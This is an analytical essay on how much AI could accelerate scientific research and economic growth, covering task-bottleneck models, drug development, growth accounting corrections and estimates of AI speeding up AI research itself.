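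Jones reports that θ was below zero in each of the hundreds of fields examined, and about −1 in the median field. This is good evidence that a strong contributor can't fully make up for a weak one. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the study compared people, not tasks, and each author may have done a little of everything. The most-cited scientists may also save their best ideas for their strongest colleagues, in which case a mixed team's paper would do badly even if its weaker member did nothing wrong. According to the abstract, people tend to team up with others of similar impact, so mixed teams are unusual.

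Jones also considers past cases in which machines became vastly better than people at important research tasks. Economists spend much of their time analysing data, and a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand. Yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't seem to be advancing thousands of times faster than before. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by similarly large factors, but astronomers still don't understand dark matter.

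More recently, AlphaFold made it much easier to find a protein's shape, but drug designers still have to find a compound that affects the protein, show that it isn't toxic, and test it in animals and people. Jones thinks AlphaFold helps but doesn't expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast.

These examples are persuasive about the direction of the effect but vague about its size. Nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, as Jones admits, and nobody knows how fast economists would have progressed without computers. If the easy questions had run out by the time economists got computers, the computers may have helped a lot even though progress only held steady.

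New tools can also create work for people. Flanagan, writing for the OECD, notes that automated gene sequencing created demand for new skills and even new disciplines, such as bioinformatics. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite a study by Cavalli which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, because somebody had to interpret and validate its predictions. Forecasters who count only the tasks AI takes over will therefore overestimate its eventual share of the work.

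### Can scientists get round the bottlenecks?

The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, which is probably its biggest weakness. When factories first adopted electricity, they mostly used it to replace steam and gained little. Large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the factory floor. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's 2025 draft describes an argument by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan that science is at the same early stage. Scientists now use AI to speed up familiar steps such as literature reviews, but they might eventually rebuild research around AI systems that learn continuously from new data and look for cases that existing theories can't explain.

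Tasks that look like bottlenecks today may disappear if faster tasks can replace them. A chemist who can trust a simulation no longer needs the experiment, so its speed doesn't matter. But it is hard to know when to trust a simulation. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for materials able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said that the recommended materials had problems binding to the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had not set out to identify new materials conclusively, so on either account someone still had to check whether the materials worked.

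Scientists can also relieve a bottleneck without removing it, by choosing better experiments. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl build this into their own model. They divide research into finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it, and they multiply the productivity of the four stages together:

scientific productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The design term is the chance that a test succeeds, and the testing term is the number of tests a scientist can do in a given time. If the chance of success doubles, scientific productivity doubles, even if testing is slow. In Jones's model, a twofold improvement in one of four stages that each receive a quarter of the spending would raise progress by only about 16 per cent.

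The two models give such different results because they describe different improvements. If AI produces the same designs more quickly, it saves the designer's time, but the laboratory still has to run as many tests, which is Jones's case. If AI produces better designs, the laboratory needs fewer tests for each success. At the 11 per cent success rate of OpenAI's protein designs, a laboratory needs about nine tests per success, and at 22 per cent it would need between four and five. But the gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Starting from 11 per cent, perfect designs would make the laboratory about nine times as productive, and after that only faster testing would help.

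A related objection is that science depends more on a few great successes than on its weakest step. Jones compares research to opening doors along a corridor, where most lead to broom closets but a few lead to palaces. The gene-editing method CRISPR is one of his palaces. A failed project doesn't spoil a successful one in another laboratory in the way that one failed part can destroy a rocket. If AI helped scientists make another discovery as important as CRISPR, that could matter more than speeding up a thousand ordinary projects.

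This objection is right about science as a whole, but each project, including one that becomes a great success, still has its own bottlenecks. AI can make great successes more common by helping scientists choose better ideas to test or by letting them test more. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas a year and one idea in a hundred is excellent. Its chance of finding at least one excellent idea in a year is about 10 per cent. If AI improves the selection so that one idea in 20 is excellent, the chance rises to about 40 per cent with no extra tests. A thousand more ideas of the old quality would leave the chance at about 10 per cent, because the laboratory would still test only ten a year.

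### How much human judgement will remain

Jones leaves open how many human tasks AI will take over. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that people will keep doing some of them for roughly the next ten years, because those tasks require judgement. They use "judgement" to mean the ability to see what matters, to weigh conflicting aims, and to guess at causes when data are scarce. They expect AI to help scientists more than it replaces them.

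In Jones's terms, the amount of judgement in research limits how much machines can speed up progress. Even infinitely good machines could make progress only nine times as fast if judgement makes up half of what people now do in research, or 225 times as fast if it makes up a tenth.

The assumption is reasonable, but AI has advanced quickly since they made it. Their chapter, from March 2026, credits AI in mathematics mainly with solving competition-level problems. Seven months later, AI was proving famous conjectures. People had chosen those conjectures, though, so the results provide less evidence about whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking.

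Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also stress that scientists need to know how to use AI, which Jones's model omits. In their account, when AI becomes good enough for a new task, only scientists with the right training can use it well. If few have that training, those who do are expensive to hire and laboratories gain less. Training probably matters less as AI gets easier to use, as they acknowledge in the 2025 draft. Scientists need hardly any training to use a chatbot, but may need a lot to use a system that runs a laboratory's experiments.

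### Pure mathematics and drug development

Pure mathematics is close to the best case for AI, because nearly all the work is thinking, writing and calculating. Suppose mathematicians spend 70 per cent of their effort on proving, checking and writing up results, and 30 per cent on choosing problems and understanding what others have proved. If AI did the first part perfectly and for free, and mathematicians moved all their effort to the second, progress could be about 11 times as fast under Jones's formula. The 70 per cent is only a guess, and the result is sensitive to it, ranging from 4 times as fast at 50 per cent to 100 times as fast at 90 per cent.

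Some of the remaining work is hard to speed up. A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl point out that people still have to judge whether the result is a worthwhile contribution. Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can build on it, unless they leave that later work to AI too.

In drug development, much of the work takes place in laboratories and hospitals. AI may suggest a molecule in minutes, but a chemist has to make it and a biologist has to test it in living cells and animals. Many scientists already have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that as hypotheses become almost effortless to generate, the capacity to test them becomes the limit, and that public money should shift from ideas to instruments and other infrastructure. Robots could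 add to that capacity, but they can't speed up biological processes such as aging in mice.

Clinical trials are harder still to speed up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Trials and approval typically take eight years. If those eight years come on top of the ten, cutting design to one month would reduce the total from 18 years to just over eight, so a new drug would arrive about 2.2 times as fast. If the ten years already includes trials and approval, design takes only about two years, and the drug would arrive at most 1.25 times as fast.

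AI can help with parts of a trial, such as finding suitable patients and analysing the results. But a trial that measures whether patients are still alive after three years must still follow them for three years. Regulators can shorten the wait by accepting an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, though they then risk approving a drug that shrinks tumours without helping people to live longer.

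Companies can test many drugs at once, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of discovery. If twice as many good candidates entered trials from now on, twice as many drugs could reach patients each year from about the end of 2034. The obstacle is the cost of trials, which take about half of what companies spend on drug R&D. If AI made all the earlier work free and companies put the savings into trials, they could run about twice as many trials and get about twice as many drugs, however many candidates AI designed. Jones's formula gives the same answer when θ is minus infinity, which is appropriate because no amount of design work can replace a trial that regulators require.

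Better drug candidates would help more than additional ones. If drugs passed each of the three phases 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, twice as many trials would produce about 3.5 times as many successful drugs. Forecasters judging whether AI is speeding up medicine should therefore give much more weight to how often AI-designed drugs pass their trials than to how many such drugs companies announce.

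## Converting faster research into economic growth

How much the economy gains from faster research depends partly on how much of its growth comes from research. The heads of the leading AI companies expect research to be one of the main ways AI makes people richer and healthier. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also doubted that AI would automate scientists early, argue that research adds much less to growth than most people assume.

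### The case for research

Dario Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. According to Erdil and Barnett, Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but thinks AI's effect on scientific progress will probably "surpass everything else". All three run companies that need to raise money, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think it reasonable to discount their views for that reason.

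Growth theory offers a better argument. Only one bakery can use an oven at a time, and each extra oven helps a bakery less than the last one did. But every bakery in the world can use the same recipe at once. Many economists therefore think that living standards can't keep rising for long unless people keep having new ideas. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl use a simple version of this theory:

growth rate of knowledge = productivity of scientists × number of scientists

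If AI doubles the productivity of scientists, knowledge grows twice as fast every year from then on. Using AI to make office work more efficient instead raises output once, after which it grows at its old rate again.

Economists' forecasts differ widely depending on which of these effects they include. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 per cent over ten years, and GDP by at most 0.90 per cent. He leaves out any change in how science works because he thinks large changes are unlikely so soon. In a thought experiment rather than a forecast, the economist Charles Jones has considered what would follow if AI sped up innovation so much that the economy grew by 10 per cent a year.

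Economic models in which AI produces ideas can generate very fast growth. Benjamin Jones, whose model of research bottlenecks gave the speed-ups in the last section, cites as an example a 2019 paper he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. But if discoveries get harder to make, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found, doubling scientists' productivity raises the growth rate only temporarily.

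Charles Jones has since become more cautious. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, the tasks that people still perform limit the gains from automating the others. Output is only 4 per cent higher after 20 years than it would have been at the old growth rate, and 19 per cent higher after 40.

Supporters of research can also point to its returns to society. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated these returns for the whole economy, allowing for delays, the investment needed to put ideas to use, and benefits that cross borders. Even on conservative assumptions, they found that the benefits were many times the cost. ITIF's *Each Dollar of R&D Investment in the United States Returns $5* (2021) puts their figure at about five dollars for every dollar spent.

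### Erdil and Barnett's estimate

Erdil and Barnett start from the growth of US labour productivity, which averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 percentage points of that.

They then estimate how much of it came from research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points a year to privately funded research. The government funds only about a quarter of US research, but its research may bring more benefit to people outside the project. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) originally estimated that government research was responsible for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Together these come to 0.4 points a year, half of total factor productivity growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

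About half of labour productivity growth came from capital deepening. Erdil and Barnett think that much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. As support, they note that the country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, a five-to-one ratio that matches their shares of productivity growth (50 per cent and 10 per cent).

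Finally, Erdil and Barnett argue that if a firm uses AI to invent a better battery, its rivals can learn from the design, and much of the benefit goes to them and their customers. The firm keeps more of the benefit when it uses AI to process invoices. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect developers to earn most of their revenue from ordinary work, and AI to be used mostly for such work.

They accept that a technology that could do all R&D, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think a technology able to do all R&D would be worth even more in the rest of the economy.

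### Checking the figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 0.2 points covers less than Erdil and Barnett suggest. The bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the figure includes only spillovers, so users who want the total effect have to add the direct benefit to the firm that paid for the research. The bureau leaves this benefit out to avoid counting it twice, because its productivity statistics already include laboratories and researchers' time among the inputs.

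The direct benefit is counted as part of capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 0.1 percentage points a year from 1987 to 2024.

The estimate for government research has also changed. ITIF (2023), a US think tank, reported the original figure of a quarter, but the December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's study gives a fifth. The effect on the total is small:

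| | Erdil and Barnett | With the newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Government research | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Direct benefit to firms from their own research | Left out | 0.1 |
| Total, in percentage points a year | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Share that comes from research | 21% | 24% |

So Erdil and Barnett's result still holds after the corrections, which raise research's share of labour productivity growth from a fifth to about a quarter. But the underlying figures are very uncertain.

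The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates private research's contribution of 0.2 points by multiplying the growth of the stock of private research by an assumed rate of return, then dividing the result by the previous year's output. Its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the assumed return as 30 per cent a year. If the true return were 60 per cent, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

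The same note assumes a return of only 10 per cent for government research, because the bureau thought much of it had little commercial use. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent for government research outside defence. They went through the history of US research budgets since the Second World War, picked out changes that the state of the economy probably hadn't caused, and looked at what happened to productivity afterwards. This is better evidence than an assumption, but it depends on separating a small effect from everything else that happened over the following 15 years. They could not get a clear estimate for defence research, so their figure of a fifth leaves out any contribution from it.

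The match between spending and growth is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm decides how much to spend on research based on what it will gain itself. The 0.2 points measure what other firms gain, so there is no particular reason for that figure to match what firms spend.

### Does capital deepening depend on research?

A more serious objection is that when technical progress makes better equipment possible, growth accounting attributes the whole gain to the equipment, even though firms couldn't have bought it before someone invented it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges this problem in its technical note.

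In the standard model of long-run growth, better technology makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment until the return on it falls back to its usual level. By then, labour productivity has risen by the original gain divided by labour's share of output, which is about 0.6 in the United States. Research that adds 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity therefore adds 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points a year, to labour productivity, which is a third of labour productivity growth.

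Also assuming that research causes all growth in total factor productivity raises its contribution to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 points, which is three-quarters of growth. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, since productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. They are probably right, but research's share of growth could be anywhere from a fifth to well over half, depending on how much one thinks research made the other sources of growth possible.

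Epoch AI accepts that capital deepening depends on earlier research, but replies that at any given time more growth comes from using existing inventions than from starting new research. This is a good reply for a five-year forecast, since hospitals could go on buying scanners for years even if all research stopped tomorrow, but it is weaker for a fifty-year forecast.

### High returns from a small activity

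Research could return five dollars on every dollar and still account for only a fifth of growth, because the United States spends about 3 per cent of its GDP on research. Suppose a year of this spending permanently raises output by 0.4 per cent. If we discount future benefits at 5 per cent a year, the gain is worth 0.4 / 0.05, or 8 per cent of a year's GDP. Each dollar of research then returns about $2.70.

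On the same assumptions, a return of five dollars would require research to add 0.75 points a year. So Jones and Summers's estimate implies a larger contribution than Erdil and Barnett's, but less than twice as large. Part of the difference may come from better health, which Jones and Summers consider but productivity statistics mostly omit.

Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times as much as a 1 per cent increase in research does. They add that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and treat this as a further reason to automate ordinary work.

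By their figures, however, a limited supply of AI workers would raise output more in research than across the whole economy. In a country with 100 million workers, five million of them in research, adding 50,000 AI workers to research would increase research labour by 1 per cent and eventually raise output by about 0.12 per cent. Spreading the same 50,000 across the economy would increase labour by only 0.05 per cent and raise output by 0.03 per cent. Each AI worker would therefore add about four times as much output in research. If we allow for the third of research spending that doesn't go on wages, the ratio falls to a little under three.

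Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is right if AI workers become so cheap that firms can add them everywhere, since there is far more ordinary work to do than research. But if chips remain scarce, society would gain more from an extra AI worker in research than in ordinary work, as long as it could do both equally well. The firm paying for the chips might still prefer to use them to process invoices, because it would keep more of the benefit. This gives governments and foundations a reason to pay for AI research time.

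### A worked comparison

The last section gave a speed-up of 1.44 times for research if AI became infinitely good at half the tasks that machines do now and took over none of the human ones. If research currently adds 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth, it would then add 0.4 × 1.44, or about 0.58 points, an increase of 0.18 points a year.

For ordinary work, Epoch AI estimates that doubling output in 10 per cent of the tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1 to 2 per cent. This gain happens once. If faster research adds 0.18 per cent to GDP each year, its total gain would overtake a 1 per cent gain after about six years and a 2 per cent gain after about 11.

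That comparison is of output in a single year. Measured by total extra output since the start, the gain from research would take about twice as long to overtake the one-off gain, because the economy would have had the full one-off gain during all the years when the gain from research was still small.

It also assumes that research raises productivity immediately. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in government research budgets clearly raised productivity only after 8 to 15 years. Part of that delay is the time agencies take to spend the money, which might not apply to faster research. Firms' own research may also raise productivity sooner. But new knowledge still has to become a product, and people have to start using it.

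Rising difficulty also slows things down. If a 1 per cent increase in research eventually raises output by 0.12 per cent, then making research 1.44 times as productive eventually raises output by a factor of 1.44 to the power of 0.12. That is a gain of about 4.5 per cent, after which growth returns to its old rate. The gain after t years is roughly

gain = (1.44 − 0.44e^(−t/30))^0.12 − 1

where 30 is 0.12 divided by the original growth of 0.004 a year. The extra growth starts at 0.18 points and gradually fades. The number of years that research needs to overtake the one-off gain then looks like this:

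| Assumptions about research | To overtake a gain of 1% | To overtake a gain of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off at once, never gets harder | 6 years | 11 years |
| Pays off at once, gets harder | 7 years | 16 years |
| Pays off after 8 years, gets harder | 15 years | 24 years |
| Pays off after 15 years, gets harder | 22 years | 31 years |

Delays matter more than rising difficulty when the one-off gain is small, but less when it is large, because rising difficulty eventually makes the benefit from faster research level off. Epoch AI's larger estimate of the one-off gain, for doubling output in half of all remote tasks, is 6 to 10 per cent. With rising difficulty, the benefit from research that is 1.44 times as fast would never reach that level.

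These results depend heavily on the 1.44 figure. If AI also took over half of the human research tasks, and research machines became ten times better, research would be 4.1 times as fast in Jones's model. This would at first add 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, and the gains would overtake a one-off gain of 2 per cent in about two years, plus any delay. If AI can do only parts of research, then, ordinary work should matter more for the next decade or two. Anyone who expects AI to do most research soon has good reason to disagree, though such a capable AI would presumably also do far more than 10 per cent of remote tasks.

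The one-off gain may also arrive slowly, because firms need time to reorganise their work. If a gain of 1 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, it would add 0.1 percentage points a year. Research that paid off immediately would add more from the start, at 0.18 points a year.

### Bottlenecks between industries

The comparison treats the economy as if it made one product, but research may speed up a lot in the fields that serve one industry and hardly at all in those that serve another. Benjamin Jones calls the result a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each research project and industries with slow progress hold back the economy.

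The economist William Baumol described the reason in the 1960s. As an industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Workers and spending shift towards industries such as nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Further progress in the first industry then affects a shrinking part of the economy.

Suppose an economy consists of software and nursing, with half of its workers in each, and people always want the two in the same proportions. Productivity used to rise by 1 per cent a year in both. Then AI makes software research so fast that productivity there rises by 10 per cent a year, while nursing stays at 1 per cent. If workers move to wherever demand requires them, the result is:

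| | Share of workers in software | Growth of productivity overall |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5.3% |
| After 20 years | 15% | 2.3% |
| After 40 years | 3% | 1.3% |

By the fortieth year, growth is almost back to 1 per cent because nearly everyone works as a nurse, even though software is still improving as quickly as it did in the first year.

Real economies are more flexible than this, because people buy more of what gets cheap and invent new uses for it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that such shifts, together with people's tendency to spend more on services as they get richer, reduced US growth by about 25 per cent between 1948 and 2014. That is a substantial loss but far from the collapse in the example. AI could cause a greater loss if it speeds up some fields of research much more than others, as it seems to be doing with mathematics and biology.

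The second bottleneck gives ordinary automation no advantage over research, since AI that writes software for firms also leaves the nurses' work unchanged. But it does mean that forecasters should not apply the speed-up in the most successful field to the whole economy. If AI made research 1.44 times as fast in fields that account for half of research's contribution to growth, and changed nothing in the others, the extra growth would start at 0.09 points instead of 0.18, even before workers moved.

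Benjamin Jones still thinks that a modest acceleration would matter enormously in the long run. If living standards grow by 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the rate since 1870, people become about 15 times richer over 150 years. At 2.6 per cent, which is 1.44 times as fast, they become almost 50 times richer. This calculation assumes that AI speeds up all growth, not only the part that comes from research, and that the acceleration lasts. If AI sped up only 0.4 of the original 1.8 percentage points by the same factor, people would be about 19 times richer after 150 years, or less if ideas kept getting harder to find.

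### What the 2026 figures can show

So far, AI has affected the US economy mostly through spending on data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that this investment will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than went into canals, railways or electrification during the country's booms in each. Five large technology companies alone expect to invest over $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020.

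The data-centre boom has raised GDP by much less than the amount spent on it. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate an economy without the boom, and found that the spending itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. Furman attributes about another 0.3 per cent to the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, for a total of 0.6 per cent. If the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, most of this effect would reverse.

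Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains from using AI, so the 0.6 per cent figure can't show whether such gains exist. Neither this figure nor the size of the investment is evidence of how much AI has done for science.

Productivity statistics are more relevant, but they don't show whether faster research is raising economic growth either. The latest annual growth in labour productivity, 2.4 per cent, is close to the long-run average, and Carollo and colleagues doubt that AI caused the recent pickup. If research takes 8 to 15 years to affect productivity, the work that AI sped up in 2026 will affect it between 2034 and 2041. A surge in productivity next year would more likely come from firms using AI in ordinary work than from faster research, and a slump would not mean that the research had failed.

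Some of the benefits may never appear in productivity figures. If AI helps to cure a disease that mostly affects retired people, they will live longer, but output per hour worked will hardly change. So Amodei's forecast about medicine could come true with little effect on measured productivity.

Even the benefits that do appear will be hard to detect. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, a change about four times as large as the 0.18 points in the worked example. Averaging over longer periods only partly helps, because the averages also vary. Growth averaged 1.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, 0.6 per cent from 2007 to 2019, and 1.0 per cent from 2019 to 2025. An extra 0.18 points from research could easily go unnoticed, even after ten years.

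## Measuring the automation of AI research itself

Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounts for only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth, and AI research is a small part of all research. Forecasters still have good reason to track AI research separately, because better AI could help researchers improve AI faster. If that happens, AI will reach every level of ability sooner than past trends suggest, including those needed for drug design or office work.

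### The feedback loop

Suppose AI did all the work of improving AI software on a fixed number of chips. Each improvement would add to the research effort, because the same chips could run more AI researchers or better ones. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement would also take more work than the last. Progress would accelerate only if the added research effort more than made up for this rising difficulty.

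In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the one before (2 to the power of 1/1.2). The AI researchers have meanwhile become twice as productive, so they finish in 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much work and 1.2 times as long. Small differences in r add up quickly. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

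| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 7 months | 7 weeks |

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought put r for AI software at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every value of r in the table. They base this on estimates from narrower fields, such as image recognition (1.4), linear programming (1.1) and computer chess (0.8). They conclude that software improvements alone have about a 50 per cent chance of producing acceleration.

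They are more confident about two other loops. AI could design better chips, a loop for which they think r is probably around 4, and they give it a 65 per cent chance of producing acceleration by itself. AI and robots could also build more chips, and they give that loop an 80 per cent chance. The loops reinforce one another, so their estimate rises to 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and 90 per cent for all three.

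These are rough judgements, as Davidson and colleagues say. They apply only after AI has taken over all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Even then, the acceleration would eventually end, because r falls as a technology approaches its physical limits.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Erdil and Barnett accept that the software loop might have about an even chance of accelerating if research required only thought. In their Epoch AI article, they argue that research also requires experiments, which use computing power, so even a million AI researchers with brilliant ideas would have to wait for chips to test those ideas.

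Nobody has a good estimate of how far thought can replace experiments in AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use one from manufacturing. Economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories is about 0.7, so if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, factories use only about 7 per cent more machines per worker. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. Extra workers in a factory with a fixed number of machines add less and less, eventually almost nothing.

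The same formula can be applied to AI research. Suppose thought and computing power matter equally to begin with, and the computing power stays fixed. The pace of research then rises as follows:

| Increase in thought | Pace if the elasticity is 0.7 | Pace if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

(In Benjamin Jones's model of research, 0.7 corresponds to a θ of about −0.4, a weaker bottleneck than the −1 used earlier.)

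With an elasticity of 0.7, the pace can never exceed five times the original, so rising difficulty must eventually slow progress. Erdil and Barnett think a loop limited to software would peter out before AI became ten times as efficient.

Erdil and Barnett's strongest evidence from AI itself is that, of the fields they compared, it has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether thought could replace them. The comparison with factories is also distant, because an AI researcher can sometimes get the same information from a smaller experiment, while a car factory can't press doors with a smaller press. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor, but consider a software-only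 loop unlikely until there is better evidence.

The two sides are closer on chips. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could help produce more of them, but only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and probably in much of the rest of the economy, which would make ordinary automation part of the loop.

### A task list for AI research

A forecaster needs a list of the tasks in AI research to measure how much of it machines already do. O*NET is too vague for this. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

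Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of over 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. One group of tasks, for instance, covers watching training runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course. Epoch AI split up any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. It rates each task by how much of it current AI does:

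| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI based the ratings on its own judgement and warns that the list may be incomplete or go out of date as AI changes how people do research.

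OpenAI has since used the list to sort the work its researchers give to agents. In September, it reported that use had grown in all six categories since January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. This is some evidence that AI would rate lower on deciding what to work on than on building. But counting words understates planning, because a decision worth millions of dollars may take only one sentence.

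OpenAI's "research intern" probably deserves a 3 or a 4 on many well-defined tasks. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

AI can have a high average rating across a project's tasks but save only a little time. Suppose a project takes 100 days and consists of 60 tasks, done one after another. AI does 48 of them from start to finish, but these are mostly short and used to take 36 days in total. The other 12 take 64 days, including 40 spent waiting for training runs. If AI is rated 5 out of 5 on the first group and 1 on the second, its average rating is 4.2, and it has automated 80 per cent of the tasks. But the project still takes 64 days. If people need six more days to check the AI's work, it takes 70 days, which is only 1.4 times as fast as before.

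Now suppose AI also gets better at choosing experiments, so the project needs half as many training runs. The time falls from 70 days to 50, even though AI has improved at only one task and the average rating has barely changed. A forecaster who uses the list should therefore weight each task by the time it takes, and keep updating the weights as the bottlenecks change.

### What the companies report

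AI developers publish many figures about their own use of AI, but most measure activity. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, comparable to a salary. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

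Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used a standard economic formula to estimate that this could make each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their other work hasn't sped up. It hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other.

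Kwa's estimate changes more if the new code is worth less. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase amounts to about 4.4-fold, and the estimate falls to around two. People may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

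Research also depends on computing power, so AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. On one set of assumptions that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress 1.8 times as fast.

Asking the researchers directly gives less reliable answers. Technical workers surveyed by METR recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Interviews are better for learning which parts of the work still need people. At a workshop in July 2025, one successful researcher said that AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours, but only on well-chosen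 tasks.

The best evidence so far comes from an outside team from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

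This was faster than some experts had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

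If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI improves through both computing power and better methods. If each contributes half and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require both thought and experiments. With an elasticity of 1 between the two, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much thought. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but such reports have been too high before.

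This does not refute Erdil and Barnett. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take about six times as much thought if the elasticity is 1 and about 12 times as much if it is 0.7, and nobody can measure the increase in thought well enough to tell which is right. The difference would be clear only after a much larger increase. A hundred times as much thought would make research ten times as fast if the elasticity is 1, but less than four times as fast if it is 0.7.

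### Obstacles to measuring it from outside

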